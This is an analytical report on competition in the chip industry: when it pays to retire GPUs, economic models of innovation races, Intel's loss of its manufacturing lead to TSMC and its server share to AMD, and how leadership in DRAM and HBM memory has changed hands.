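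Replacing a working chip makes sense when running it costs more than buying and running a new one with the same output. The table compares the electricity needed to match the peak 16-bit speed of one H100. It uses Nvidia's speed and power ratings and assumes chips run at full power all year, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip and launch year | Chips needed | Power | Electricity per year |
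|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (2025) | 0.4 | 0.56 kW | $390 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 0.7 kW | $490 |
| A100 (2020) | 3.2 | 1.3 kW | $890 |
| V100 (2017) | 7.9 | 2.4 kW | $1,700 |
| P100 (2016) | 53 | 13 kW | $9,300 |

Buying this much capacity as B300s costs about $17,000, or $4,250 a year over four years. Replacing an H100 would save only $100 a year in electricity, far too little to justify the purchase. Electricity savings alone don't justify replacing a V100 either, but they do justify replacing a P100. These figures leave out cooling, servers and floor space, which add more to the cost of older chips because more of them are needed for the same capacity.

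Actual retirements fit this pattern fairly well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 a year earlier. The P100 was retired about ten years after its launch and the V100 about eight. The chips still worked. Nvidia had also dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, so the end of software support can make a chip obsolete before the cost of its electricity does.

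Sceptics quoted by SpaceDaily, including the investor Michael Burry, put the realistic life of AI chips at two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's usual estimate of four to six. The same article cites a 9% annual failure rate from Meta. Zeoli considers this a misreading because Meta counted interruptions to a training run, not replaced cards, and most memory errors go away once the GPU switches to spare memory and restarts. On a research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, operators replaced six cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 figure is based on only 146 days, but the A100 data cover nearly two and a half years and are hard to reconcile with widespread burnout.

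Resale prices fall slowly at first and then faster. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 the second-hand price of an A100 had fallen 84.2%, to $1,900, and that of a V100 had fallen 99.4%, to $60. If value had halved every 1.7 years, in line with improvements in performance per dollar, the A100 would have kept about 9% of its original price instead of 16%, and the V100 about 4% instead of less than 1%.

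The likely reason is that an old chip is worth only the difference between what its computation sells for and what it costs to run. As new chips make computation cheaper, that difference can reach zero while the old chip still works. The researchers also built a working 128-V100 cluster for $32,000, less than the price of a single B300. Under the assumptions in the table, a year's electricity for its GPUs would cost about $27,000, so Khan and Mann's warning about energy does apply to chips this old.

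Slower progress would delay this point, because the price of computation would take longer to fall to an old chip's running cost. A chip falls to a tenth of the best available TPP per dollar after 3.3 doublings, which take 5.6 years at the current rate and 13 years if each doubling takes four years. Demand for lighter workloads can extend a chip's life further. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners can move older chips to such tasks, and Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that cheap, freely downloadable models keep older Nvidia chips useful. Ornn sells data on GPU prices and has an interest in that market.

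The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s on contracts that run into 2029, nine years after deployment. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this partly to power constraints, which could disappear. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, so the value of old chips in a shortage does not reliably predict their value in normal conditions.

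When chips stay useful for longer, past purchases count for more. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues and nobody retires any chips, today's stock will make up only 15% of capacity in two years. About half of the growth, in proportional terms, comes from better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that in leading systems the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If chips stopped improving but their number kept growing 1.6-fold a year, today's stock would make up 39% of capacity after two years.

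Most of the AI chips already in use are Nvidia's, and they would stay in use even if a rival started to win new orders. A follower selling cheap new chips would also have to compete with cheap used Nvidia chips. But Nvidia's own new chips would face the same competition, and customers who keep their chips longer leave it with less revenue to fund its next design.

### Races in which the follower gives up

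Economists have studied how a lead affects a rival's willingness to invest, mainly in models of companies racing for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a tiny head start can end the competition. In its simplest model, a company's chance of making a discovery grows with its research experience, and the project is profitable for one company but not for two. If both continue, the company that started earlier will be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit, and it will never quit after that. The follower foresees this and drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck.

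This result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a race in discrete steps, in which a company can take one step at a time, or two at more than twice the cost, and learns its rival's choice only afterwards. When the companies are level, both take two steps at a time. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step at a time. When the gap is one step, each company has to keep its choice of pace unpredictable.

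For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, a double step costs 20 and a single step 8, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step, the follower can pay 20 for a double step and tie, which gives it an even chance of winning. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 40% of the time, which makes the follower indifferent between taking a double step and giving up. The follower gives up 76% of the time. A larger prize makes companies that are level or one step apart compete for longer, but it does not bring back a follower two steps behind.

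In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. When progress is uncertain, the follower may stay in the race, but Harris and Vickers (1987) show in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader still makes the greater effort. Both sides try harder as the gap narrows.

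### Races that start again

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an industry with no final prize, where two companies improve their technology one step at a time and are never more than one step apart. When they are level, competition keeps their profits low, so each has a strong incentive to get ahead. A company that is behind can only draw level and face that competition again, so tougher competition discourages it from innovating. It can also copy the leader for free, at an average rate h.

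The model can be used to calculate how long a lead lasts when each step adds less. If a step multiplies productivity by γ, the leader's profit is π = 1 − 1/γ of the industry's revenue. Under the toughest competition, two level companies each innovate at the rate n₀ = √(h² + 2π) − h, and a laggard innovates at the rate √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀. The average length of a lead is 1/(the laggard's rate + h).

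In this model, slower progress lengthens leads when followers have to pay for their own research, but makes little difference when they can copy. When copying is slow (h = 0.2), a lead lasts about 2.0 periods if each step doubles productivity and 3.1 periods if each step raises it by 20%. The smaller lead lasts longer because the laggard has less reason to chase it. When copying is fast (h = 1), the lead lasts about one period in both cases. Both calculations assume that a smaller step costs as much as a larger one, which seems reasonable for chips given the rising price of new processes.

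Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. Innovation, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The gap between leaders and followers was wider in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. This supports the general mechanism, but the industries included brewing, textiles and steel, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a chip designer can copy a rival.

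### Which model fits accelerators?

Accelerator designers compete again with every generation, so the model of Aghion and colleagues fits them better than a single patent race does. A company that loses one generation can win the next, and shared suppliers and public number formats make some copying easy. But the model assumes that a leader can get only one step ahead and then has no reason to innovate. Nvidia can get further ahead, and it continues to release better chips while leading.

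Software lock-in makes the market more like a patent race. If winning one generation of chips ties customers to CUDA for the next several, the prize is partly permanent, and a follower a generation or two behind may reasonably give up. Lock-in should most discourage companies that depend on selling chips to other companies.

Google and Amazon have a different reason to continue. Their custom chips are worthwhile if they cost less than buying from Nvidia at its high margins, even if they couldn't beat Nvidia's in the market. In Harris and Vickers's terms, these companies value the prize highly because they are such large customers. In the patent-race models, competition would also weaken if smaller gains reduced the value of winning, but the AI industry's growth has been increasing that value. For now, that growth may matter more to a follower's decision than the rate of technical progress.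 If demand stopped growing while each generation kept getting more expensive, followers would have much less reason to compete.

### Telling the effects apart

Researchers would need to measure the lag and the ratio separately, over at least two generations and with the same number format. If the ratio falls while the lag stays constant, slower growth alone explains the fall. If the lag shortens, know-how and shared suppliers are probably helping followers catch up. A longer lag would suggest rising costs or restricted access to technology.

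How followers invest would provide further evidence. If small leads discourage investment, companies that fall a generation behind should cut their research budgets, cancel chips or stay on older processes. If close competition encourages investment, spending should rise as the performance ratio approaches one. Total industry spending is not enough to tell which is happening, because a boom can raise every company's budget at once.

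If convergence matters to buyers, the leader's price per unit of performance should fall towards the follower's. If the leader still charges a premium after several years of near-equal performance, software or supply must be protecting the leader. If chips have longer working lives, resale values should fall more slowly and owners should retire chips later, but a shortage has the same effects. The best test would be a period when spare chips are plentiful and technical progress has clearly slowed. No such period had occurred by the end of 2025, when performance per dollar was still growing quickly.

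## How did Intel lose its manufacturing lead, and how quickly did it lose its market?

Intel designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in PCs and servers. Unlike Nvidia, it makes most of its chips in its own factories. In 2014 those factories were about three years ahead of everyone else's. Intel had lost that lead by 2018, but its customers left much more slowly. AMD, its main CPU rival, did not reach a third of server CPU sales until 2026.

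### From three years ahead to three years behind

Between 1999 and 2011, Intel started production on a new process every two years, as Shilov shows in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (2018). The 14-nanometre process then took three years and the 10-nanometre process five.

| Year | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Starts 22 nm production | Starts 28 nm production |
| 2014 | Starts 14 nm production | Starts 20 nm production |
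| 2015 | Postpones 10 nm from 2016 to 2017 | Starts 16 nm production |
| 2018 | Postpones 10 nm again, to 2019 | Starts 7 nm production |
| 2020 | Postpones its own 7 nm process | Starts 5 nm production |
| 2022 | Declares that process, now called Intel 4, ready | Starts 3 nm production |
| 2025 | Starts 18A production | Starts 2 nm production |

Intel introduced the fin-shaped transistor, which wastes less power than the older flat design, at 22 nanometres in 2011. TSMC first offered it four years later, at 16 nanometres. That gap is a better sign of Intel's early lead than process names, which don't match between the two companies. Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre one.

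In April 2018, Intel was still regularly claiming a three-year lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. That month it delayed volume production at 10 nanometres by another year, just as TSMC was starting volume production at 7. In July 2020, Intel announced that its 7-nanometre chips would be about six months late because its yield, the share of chips that work, was a year behind target. Intel called the 7-nanometre process ready in December 2022 but had released only one product on it by the spring of 2024, according to SemiAnalysis (2024). That product, a laptop processor called Meteor Lake, went on sale more than three years after TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips.

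Intel's 10-nanometre process took five years instead of the company's usual two. The three-year delay was almost exactly as long as Intel's lead over TSMC, so TSMC could overtake Intel without speeding up.

Intel has since caught up with TSMC in timing, at great expense. Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive from 2021 to 2024, staked the company on a process called 18A. *Intel's years of missteps leave it fighting for survival* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Intel committed $185 billion to new and upgraded factories while its annual sales fell by 30%. The first 18A laptop chips went on sale in January 2026, shortly after TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered production. 18A already delivers power through the back of the wafer, which TSMC will not do until its A16 process, but it packs transistors less densely than TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Intel also has little spare capacity. Counterpoint Research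 expects that Apple, which wants a second foundry, could move only small volumes to Intel at first. Intel is still developing its next process, 14A, and warned in 2025 that it might drop 14A without a large outside customer.

### Why the 10-nanometre process failed

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. Intel's 10-nanometre process used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print the smallest features in one exposure. Intel therefore used as many as six exposures for some features, a technique called multipatterning. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and needs far fewer exposures, but Intel did not think EUV machines were ready.

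Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has ten critical layers and that 99% of chips survive each exposure. About 90% of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only about 55% would work with six.

Intel was also attempting many changes at once. It wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors in the same area as at 14 nanometres, while its chief executive at the time, Brian Krzanich, put the industry's usual gain at 1.5 to 2 times. WikiChip's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) lists other changes in the same process, including cobalt wiring and electrical contacts placed directly over the active part of the transistor. Intel achieved the density it wanted. *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), a teardown of one of the first 10-nanometre chips by the analysis firm TechInsights, found 100.8 million transistors per square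 millimetre, 2.7 times the 14-nanometre figure. But Intel could not make enough working chips at an acceptable cost, and Krzanich admitted that the company had bitten off "a little too much".

The lack of EUV is only part of the explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use it either. Intel's mistake was to combine multipatterning with an ambitious density target, and to have only improved versions of its 14-nanometre process to fall back on. Those improvements raised performance by 70% in four years, or about 14% a year.

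Gelsinger also blamed Intel's business model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, he said Intel used to carry equipment over from one process to the next because it made only its own products and had no other use for old machines. A foundry can keep old machines busy with orders from customers who don't need the latest process. Gelsinger thought reusing equipment had encouraged Intel's engineers to stay with the multipatterning they already knew when they should have adopted EUV.

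### What phone chips did for TSMC

Unlike Intel, TSMC had large orders from Apple for iPhone processors made on its newest processes. Apple now sells 220 to 250 million iPhones a year, according to Counterpoint Research. Such orders help pay for new factories, and every wafer gives engineers more evidence about what causes defects. Phone chips are also a good first product for a process that still has many defects, because they are small and each defect ruins less silicon than it would on a large server chip.

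Intel missed the smartphone market while it concentrated on PCs and data centres. The *South China Morning Post* argues in *How a decision 15 years ago contributed to Intel’s fall from grace* that making iPhone processors gave TSMC the experience it needed to pull ahead. Gelsinger said that without Apple, TSMC might not have become a leading-edge foundry at all. By comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated that Intel's Meteor Lake processors needed fewer than 20,000 wafers in a year, which gave Intel little to learn from.

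Production volume probably explains TSMC's steady progress better than it explains Intel's failure. Intel was selling very large numbers of PC and server chips when it got stuck at 10 nanometres. It could not use that demand to improve the new process because too few of the chips made with it worked for Intel to begin volume production.

High-performance computing has replaced phones as TSMC's largest business. SemiAnalysis reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, rose from 36% to 58% of TSMC's revenue, while phones fell from 46% to 29%. Nvidia's orders therefore help pay for new processes that its rivals can also use.

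### How long Intel kept its customers

In April 2018, Intel announced the latest 10-nanometre delay and reported record first-quarter revenue on the same day. Sales in its data-centre division had grown by 24% in a year. AMD had returned to the server market in 2017 with a competitive line of processors called EPYC. The second generation, which TSMC made at 7 nanometres, followed in August 2019 with up to 64 cores, compared with 28 in Intel's standard server chips. August 2019 is therefore a reasonable date for when AMD moved ahead in performance.

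The table shows AMD's share of server CPUs over time, as measured by the market research firm Mercury Research. It covers only x86 chips, which use the basic instructions that Intel and AMD processors have in common. The figures come from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*, Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* and, for the latest quarter, Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026).

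| Quarter | AMD's share of units | AMD's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 25.7% | 36.4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 33% | 46.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% | – |

Intel lost its manufacturing lead only four years after its last successful process, but it lost its market more slowly. AMD had almost no share of x86 server chips when it launched EPYC. Wccftech's *Intel Server & Client CPU Market Share Has Seen A Huge Drop* puts AMD's gain since then at nearly 28 percentage points by the third quarter of 2025, which is about 3.5 points a year. AMD gained almost eight more points in the following year. Intel still sold nearly two-thirds of x86 server chips seven years after AMD moved ahead in performance.

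AMD's share of server chip revenue grew faster than its share of units. The shares for early 2026 imply that AMD earned about 1.7 times as much per server chip as Intel, partly because its chips tend to have more cores. AMD's share of the computing power sold was therefore probably higher than its share of units, as Nvidia's is among accelerators.

These figures also understate Intel's losses, because they leave out server chips based on the rival Arm instruction set, including those that cloud companies design for themselves. But Intel still sold more server chips as its share fell. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that server CPU shipments grew by 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that AMD shipped about 53% more server chips than a year earlier and Intel about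 7% more. *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's data-centre revenue had grown by 59% in the previous quarter.

Rapid market growth may be one reason AMD's gains have accelerated, because a challenger in a growing market can win new orders without persuading anyone to replace a working Intel server. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in a year. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attributed much of the cloud demand to AI agents.

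Intel lost far more by missing new markets than it lost to AMD in servers. It bought the AI chip company Nervana in 2016, but Nvidia had moved well ahead by the time Intel released products based on Nervana's technology. Intel's AI processor, Ponte Vecchio, needed three manufacturing processes and still could not match Nvidia's chips. By September 2024, Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion and Intel $84 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the last quarter of 2026, which would put it ahead of Intel in quarterly revenue for the first time. However, AMD's total includes AI accelerators as well as CPUs.

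### The market share AMD lost after 2006

AMD had won a large part of the server market once before. Its Opteron processor, launched in 2003, could run both existing 32-bit programs and new 64-bit ones, and by 2006 AMD had about a quarter of the market. Intel responded that year with a much better processor design. AMD's next Opteron arrived late and with a serious bug, and later ones fell further behind. By 2017, AMD's share was about 1%.

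Manufacturing contributed to the decline. In 2008, AMD agreed to sell its factories to a new company, GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries was supposed to supply AMD with leading-edge chips but could not keep up with TSMC. Gelsinger counted eleven years between the sale and AMD's success, which he attributed to its move to TSMC. He was defending his decision not to split Intel in the same way, so he had reason to stress how badly the sale had gone, but the dates support his account.

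Before EPYC, AMD gained a quarter of the server market in about three years, roughly twice as fast as it later did with EPYC. It lost share once its chips fell behind, despite having existing customers. AMD could lose share again if Intel's new processes lead to better Intel server chips, but it is in a stronger position this time because it no longer depends on a struggling manufacturer.

### Did competition make Intel innovate faster?

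Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied an earlier part of this rivalry using quarterly data on PC processors from 1993 to 2004. Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters in that period. AMD spent about one-fourth as much on research as Intel, yet it matched Intel's average chip quality in mid-2000.

Their model suits chips better than that of Aghion and colleagues because a leader can be several steps ahead and has to compete with the processors its customers already own. Each quarter, consumers decide whether to keep their old processor or buy a new one, while Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending. A company that spends x on research improves its chip by one step with probability ax/(1 + ax), where a measures how efficient its research is. Followers find research easier because they can learn from the leader. In the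 estimates, a is 3.9 times as high for a company one step behind as for the leader, and 5.6 times as high for a company two steps behind.

Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to the data and then simulated the industry without AMD. In the simulation, innovation was 4.2% faster, because Intel earned more from each improvement and still had to persuade existing customers to upgrade. But prices were about 50% higher, which left consumers worse off by $12 billion a year.

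This result does not transfer easily to AI accelerators. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine. In the model, if enough buyers are new, a monopolist has less need to improve on its old chips, and competition speeds up innovation. Accelerator buyers are mostly adding capacity, so their market is closer to one with many new buyers. The result also depends on how easily followers can copy the leader. If followers have 30% to 40% of the estimated learning advantage, two equal competitors innovate more than a monopolist. If they have none, a follower that falls seven steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows down.

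Prices also seem to respond to a lost lead sooner than market share does. In the data, Intel's quality advantage had a correlation of 0.66 with its average price but only 0.39 with its share of sales. These are simple correlations from one industry, but they fit what happened later in servers, where AMD's share of revenue has stayed well above its share of units. If Nvidia's lead shrank, its prices might fall before its market share did.

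### What protected Intel, and what protects Nvidia

Businesses had decades of software written for x86, which made it expensive to move to Arm or any other kind of processor. That software gave Intel much less protection from AMD, whose chips run the same programs, and the two companies license many of each other's technologies. This helps explain how AMD could take a quarter of the market in three years and then lose it. Nvidia's position is stronger in this respect because programs written for CUDA do not run unchanged on AMD's accelerators.

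Large buyers also test a new server processor for months before they rely on it. Many avoid mixing Intel and AMD machines, because moving a running program from one to the other is difficult. These habits slow a challenger even when its chips are better. They probably protect Nvidia less, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Each buys enough chips to justify having a team of engineers test and adapt to another one, and some already design their own.

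Intel's factories also protected its market, because Intel could supply PC makers and data centres in quantities that AMD could not match, even when AMD's chips were better. AMD accused Intel of rewarding PC makers that used only Intel processors, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the dispute. Nvidia, by contrast, shares its suppliers with its rivals, so it can keep those rivals short of chips only until the suppliers expand.

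Relying on TSMC makes Nvidia less exposed to the failure that lost Intel its lead. When Intel's 10-nanometre process was late, AMD could overtake it by using another manufacturer. If TSMC's next process is late, the accelerators of AMD, Google and Amazon will be late too. Nvidia could still fall behind if it produced a bad design or if a rival moved to a new TSMC process first.

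## How often has the lead in memory chips changed hands?

Until 1992, the top position in the memory chip industry changed with almost every generation of chips. Samsung then held it for more than three decades, until SK Hynix took it in early 2025. Samsung had regained it by the end of that year. Existing software and cautious customers kept Intel ahead in sales for years after it had lost its technical lead, but memory makers have much less of that protection.

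### A product with little lock-in

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers and phones. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and is called "dynamic" because the chip has to keep refreshing the charge as it leaks away. The HBM in AI accelerators is also made of DRAM.

Manufacturers build ordinary DRAM to common standards, so a computer maker can replace one company's chip with another's. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes memory as the part of the chip industry that needs the most capital and the least design work. Customers choose mainly on price, which favours the company with the lowest production cost per bit.

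Timing matters too, because prices fall fast. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) reports that a 4-megabit chip sold for about $40 when large-scale production began and about $2 within four years. At that rate the price halves every 11 months, so a company that is a year late gets about half as much for the same chip.

### From Intel to Samsung

*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) uses the term "window of opportunity" for a change that can let latecomers overtake an established leader. The table shows what allowed each new leader in DRAM to take the lead.

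| Date | New leader | What opened the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Intel (United States) | Its 1103 chip, the first commercially successful DRAM |
| About 1980 | Japanese companies | Work on two generations at once, and investment through a downturn |
| 1980s | NEC, then Toshiba, then Hitachi (Japan) | New generations of 256 kilobits, 1 megabit and 4 megabits |
| 1992 | Samsung (South Korea) | Larger wafers, a better cell design and a recession that made equipment cheap |
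| Early 2025 | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Demand for HBM in AI accelerators |
| Late 2025 | Samsung | Probably the rising price of ordinary DRAM |

For most of the 1970s, Japanese companies caught up with each generation of DRAM just as American companies moved on to the next. They then began developing 16-kilobit and 64-kilobit chips at the same time, and had a 64-kilobit chip in 1979, almost as soon as the Americans. They also concentrated more on manufacturing than on new designs. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16-kilobit chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers in 1980, chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

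American chipmakers had held back investment after the 1973 oil shock. Between 1973 and 1978 they spent 12% of their sales on factories and equipment, while Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8%. The Japanese companies had cheap credit and belonged to large electronics groups that could support them through a downturn. Japan's government also organised a joint research programme, the VLSI Project, from 1976 to 1980. Researchers disagree about how much it contributed, since only 15% to 20% of its budget went to shared laboratories. Intel gave up DRAM in 1985.

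South Korean companies started selling DRAM in 1984 with little encouragement from their government. A public research institute had advised that only a country with over 100 million people and a large domestic market could support a chip industry. Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years and depended on help from the rest of the Samsung group. It also benefited from a trade dispute between the United States and Japan, which signed an agreement in 1986 that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. Shin argues that the higher prices gave Korean newcomers time to recover what they had spent.

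Samsung then took two technical risks. One was to adopt 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had done on a large scale. The new equipment normally cost 1.4 times as much as equipment for 6-inch wafers and was 1.8 times as productive. Because suppliers were offering discounts in a recession, Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much.

The other risk concerned the capacitors, which no longer fitted side by side on the chip's surface. Toshiba and NEC dug them into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them above it. Toshiba and NEC had production problems and had to switch to stacking, which delayed their 4-megabit chips. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992.

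The date of a prototype is a poor measure of a lead in memory chips. Toshiba produced a sample of a 16-megabit chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's sample was much faster. But Samsung was the first to mass-produce such chips, in 1991.

### How much companies learn from each other

Chipmakers get better at making a chip as they produce more of it, which should have made it hard for newcomers to overtake established companies. As many as 90% of the first chips can be defective, and experience can bring that below 10%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measures how much of this learning spreads to rivals. It uses quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of DRAM, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. The data cover 32 companies that sold DRAM to others, with an average of 18 making each generation.

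In their model, a company's cost is proportional to E^β, where E is its experience with that generation of chip:

E = own output + α × (output of other companies in the same country) + γ × (output of foreign companies)

All outputs are cumulative. If α and γ were zero, companies would learn only from their own production, and if both were one, they would learn just as much from their rivals'. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience, which means that β is about −0.32. Their estimates of α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

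This greatly reduces the advantage of an early start. Suppose a leader has made 100 million chips, a newcomer 10 million and all other companies 200 million. If companies learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 52% lower than the newcomer's. With α and γ at 0.3, the leader's experience is equivalent to making 163 million chips and the newcomer's to making 100 million, so the leader's costs are only 15% lower.

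Experience with one generation also did little to reduce the cost of the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered and five left. Each new generation erased part of the leader's advantage, which helps explain why the lead changed so often.

The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because companies don't publish their costs. Irwin and Klenow had to infer costs from prices and market shares. Results for single generations are also fragile. Allowing for a trend over time reduced the estimated learning rate for 1-megabit chips from 18% to about 1%. A later analysis of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for companies that make several products. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied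 EPROMs, another type of memory chip, and found that experience did carry over between generations.

The DRAM data also end in 1992, just as Samsung took the lead. Carry-over between chip generations probably increased after that. Samsung started developing 64-megabit and 256-megabit chips before its factories had produced any 16-megabit ones, and later used the new designs to shrink the older chip. Its 16-megabit chip shrank from 127 square millimetres in 1991 to 60 at the end of 1995, so each wafer could hold about twice as many. A rival that was late with the first version then had to compete with a much cheaper version.

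Knowledge still spread between companies, sometimes through a single person. A senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, now SK Hynix, in 2001 and introduced Samsung's production methods there. Shin, who interviewed him, considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery.

### From about twenty makers to three

By 2014, the industry had shrunk to three main companies: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Rising costs kept newcomers out. Lee reports that the cost of the smallest efficient factory rose from $4 million in 1971 to $3 billion in 2004, doubling about every three and a half years. Intel entered the industry as a start-up, but by 2004 the investment was far too large for a start-up.

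Higher costs also changed who benefited from downturns. In earlier downturns, challengers had overtaken leaders that were cutting back. After 1992, the leader, Samsung, had the most money to invest. From 1993 to 2000, it spent an average of $1.13 billion a year on DRAM, 4.7 times the average for the four main Japanese makers. It increased its investment in 1998 while its competitors reduced theirs.

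Samsung's next change of wafer size shows how this advantage could grow. A 12-inch line was 2.3 times as productive as an 8-inch one and normally cost 1.7 times as much, but Samsung, as the first large buyer, paid 1.3 times as much. Its investment per unit of output therefore fell by 43%, compared with 26% for a company paying the normal price.

A crash removed many of the remaining competitors. Manufacturers responded to a shortage in 2006 by building too much capacity. Most kept expanding in 2007, even at a loss, because they were afraid of falling behind on cost. By 2008, prices had dropped below the cost of materials, and the industry lost $8 billion in nine months. Qimonda of Germany and later Elpida of Japan left the market.

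Lee argues that avoiding another glut required both the crash, which reduced the number of companies, and high entry costs, which kept new ones out during the next boom.

Slower technical progress also protected the survivors. Every company used to have to buy new equipment for each generation, which gave challengers a chance to compete every three or four years. But Samsung began making DRAM in what it calls the 10-nanometre class in 2016, and the newest chips ten years later still belong to that class. A challenger with a slightly better process can no longer undercut the leader by much, but must still pay for an entire factory.

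Shin gives two more reasons for Samsung's long lead. Samsung could make flash memory on older DRAM production lines, so each factory earned money for longer. DRAM also became less of a commodity. A chip had to meet about ten technical standards in the early 1990s and about 330 by the DDR2 generation. Leading companies help write these standards, so they know earlier what to build.

The memory industry therefore shows that leads can last even where customers can easily switch. Samsung's lead in DRAM lasted longer than Intel's three-year advantage in manufacturing, even though Intel had far more software lock-in. This applies less directly to Nvidia, whose rivals don't have to build their own factories.

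### SK Hynix, Samsung and high-bandwidth memory

HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the manufacturer has to stack thin dies and connect them vertically. It is also harder to replace because it has to pass tests for each accelerator. SK Hynix's lead in HBM3E, the version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, took it past Samsung in total DRAM revenue in early 2025.

SK Hynix's overall lead lasted less than a year. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had been in first place for three quarters in a row, according to *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share* (Shaik, 2026). In the third quarter, Counterpoint Research put Samsung's share of DRAM revenue at 38%, SK Hynix's at 29% and Micron's at 21%, as reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

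A boom in ordinary DRAM probably explains much of Samsung's return. Total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, almost entirely because of higher prices. HBM revenue nearly doubled, so its share of the total fell by more than half, and SK Hynix's strength in HBM counted for less in the overall ranking.

The lead in HBM may soon change hands. Customers have responded well to Samsung's HBM4, the next generation, and Counterpoint Research expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. If it does, HBM will look rather like DRAM before 1992, when a new generation often brought a new leader.

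The same three companies still supply essentially all HBM, as Akimitsu found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each already has the factories and money to recover from one bad generation, so one company's lead can be short even when the group's position is secure.

### How far behind is CXMT?

The main challenger to that group is China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with state backing. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later. That was down from 10% in the second quarter of 2026, and CXMT may lose more share as its rivals sell more HBM4.

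In ordinary DRAM, CXMT was about four years behind at the start of 2025, judging by product release dates. SK Hynix launched the first DDR5 chips, the current standard, in 2020, and CXMT's reached the market in late 2024. Because DRAM now improves more slowly, a lag of this length is less of a disadvantage than it was in the 1980s.

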